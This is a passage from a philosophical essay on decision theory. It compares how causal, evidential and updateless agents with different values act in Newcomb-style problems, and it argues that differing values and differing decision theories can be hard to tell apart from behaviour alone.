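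Conflicts between earlier and later selves can also come from either a change in values or a change in how an agent evaluates her options. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a reading on which he starts to care when Tuesday begins, and regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. On Monday, he might pay to stop himself from cancelling it. The CDT agent who pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid buying a box on Tuesday behaves much as he does, but she wants the same thing on both days and changes only how she evaluates the purchase.

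The third kind of value concerns things that didn't happen. Suppose an EDT agent has lost Omega's coin toss but still cares how she would have done if she had won. If she values each dollar she would have received at more than one cent, she pays the $100, because paying is evidence that she would have received $10,000. A CDT agent with the same concern refuses, since paying now can't affect what Omega predicted.

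| Agent | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Newcomb's problem | Hitchhiker, in the city | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, wants only her own money | Defect | Two boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| CDT, also cares about her twin | Cooperate | Two boxes | Refuse | Refuse |
| CDT, also hates breaking promises | Defect | Two boxes | Pay | Refuse |
| EDT, also cares what she would have won from Omega | Cooperate | One box | Refuse | Pay |
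| UDT, wants only her own money | Cooperate | One box | Pay | Pay |

An observer who saw each agent in all four problems could tell them apart if their values were this simple. With more contrived values, no number of observations would be enough. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* notes that even rule-following behaviour can be described as maximising a somewhat contrived utility function. Similarly, a CDT agent whose only desire was to act as UDT recommends would match the last row of the table in every problem. One therefore has to restrict what counts as a value in order to say that two agents have different theories, for instance to money, health and other things that can be described without mentioning a decision theory.

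That restriction is reasonable for many purposes, but it may hide the source of the disagreement between CDT and UDT. A UDT agent wants to carry out the best plan even when, having seen the coin, she would rather keep her $100. This looks like an ideal in Gibbard's sense. A causal theorist may have the opposing ideal of never giving up money for an outcome she can no longer affect. If these ideals are what divides them, they disagree partly about what kind of agent to be, and Sobel's doubts about whether reflection would make people share their ideals apply here too.
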